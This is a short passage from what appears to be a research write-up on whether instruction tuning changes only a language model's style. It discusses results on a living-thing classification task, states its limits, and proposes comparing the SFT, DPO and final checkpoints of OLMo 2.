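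These results are evidence against the claim that tuning changes only style, because whether a model classifies a tiger as living isn't a question of style. They don't show that the instruct models gained or lost an ability, and they can't separate the effects of instruction tuning from those of preference training. Running the same task on the SFT, DPO and final checkpoints of OLMo 2 would show at which stage the change appears.
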